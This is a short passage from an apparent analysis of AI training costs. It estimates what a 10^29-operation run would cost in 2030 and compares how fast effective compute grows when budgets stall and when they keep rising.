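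A smaller run of 10²⁹ operations would cost about $28 billion in 2030 if computation per dollar keeps growing about 1.5-fold each year. A company with several times OpenAI's present revenue could pay for that, provided it could also pay for experiments and for running its models for customers.

If budgets stopped growing, better chips would still increase training compute about 1.5-fold a year. With efficiency gains of threefold a year, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, compared with 15-fold if training compute kept growing fivefold. On a logarithmic scale, that is a little more than half the pace. Efficiency gains would probably slow too if developers had less compute for experiments.
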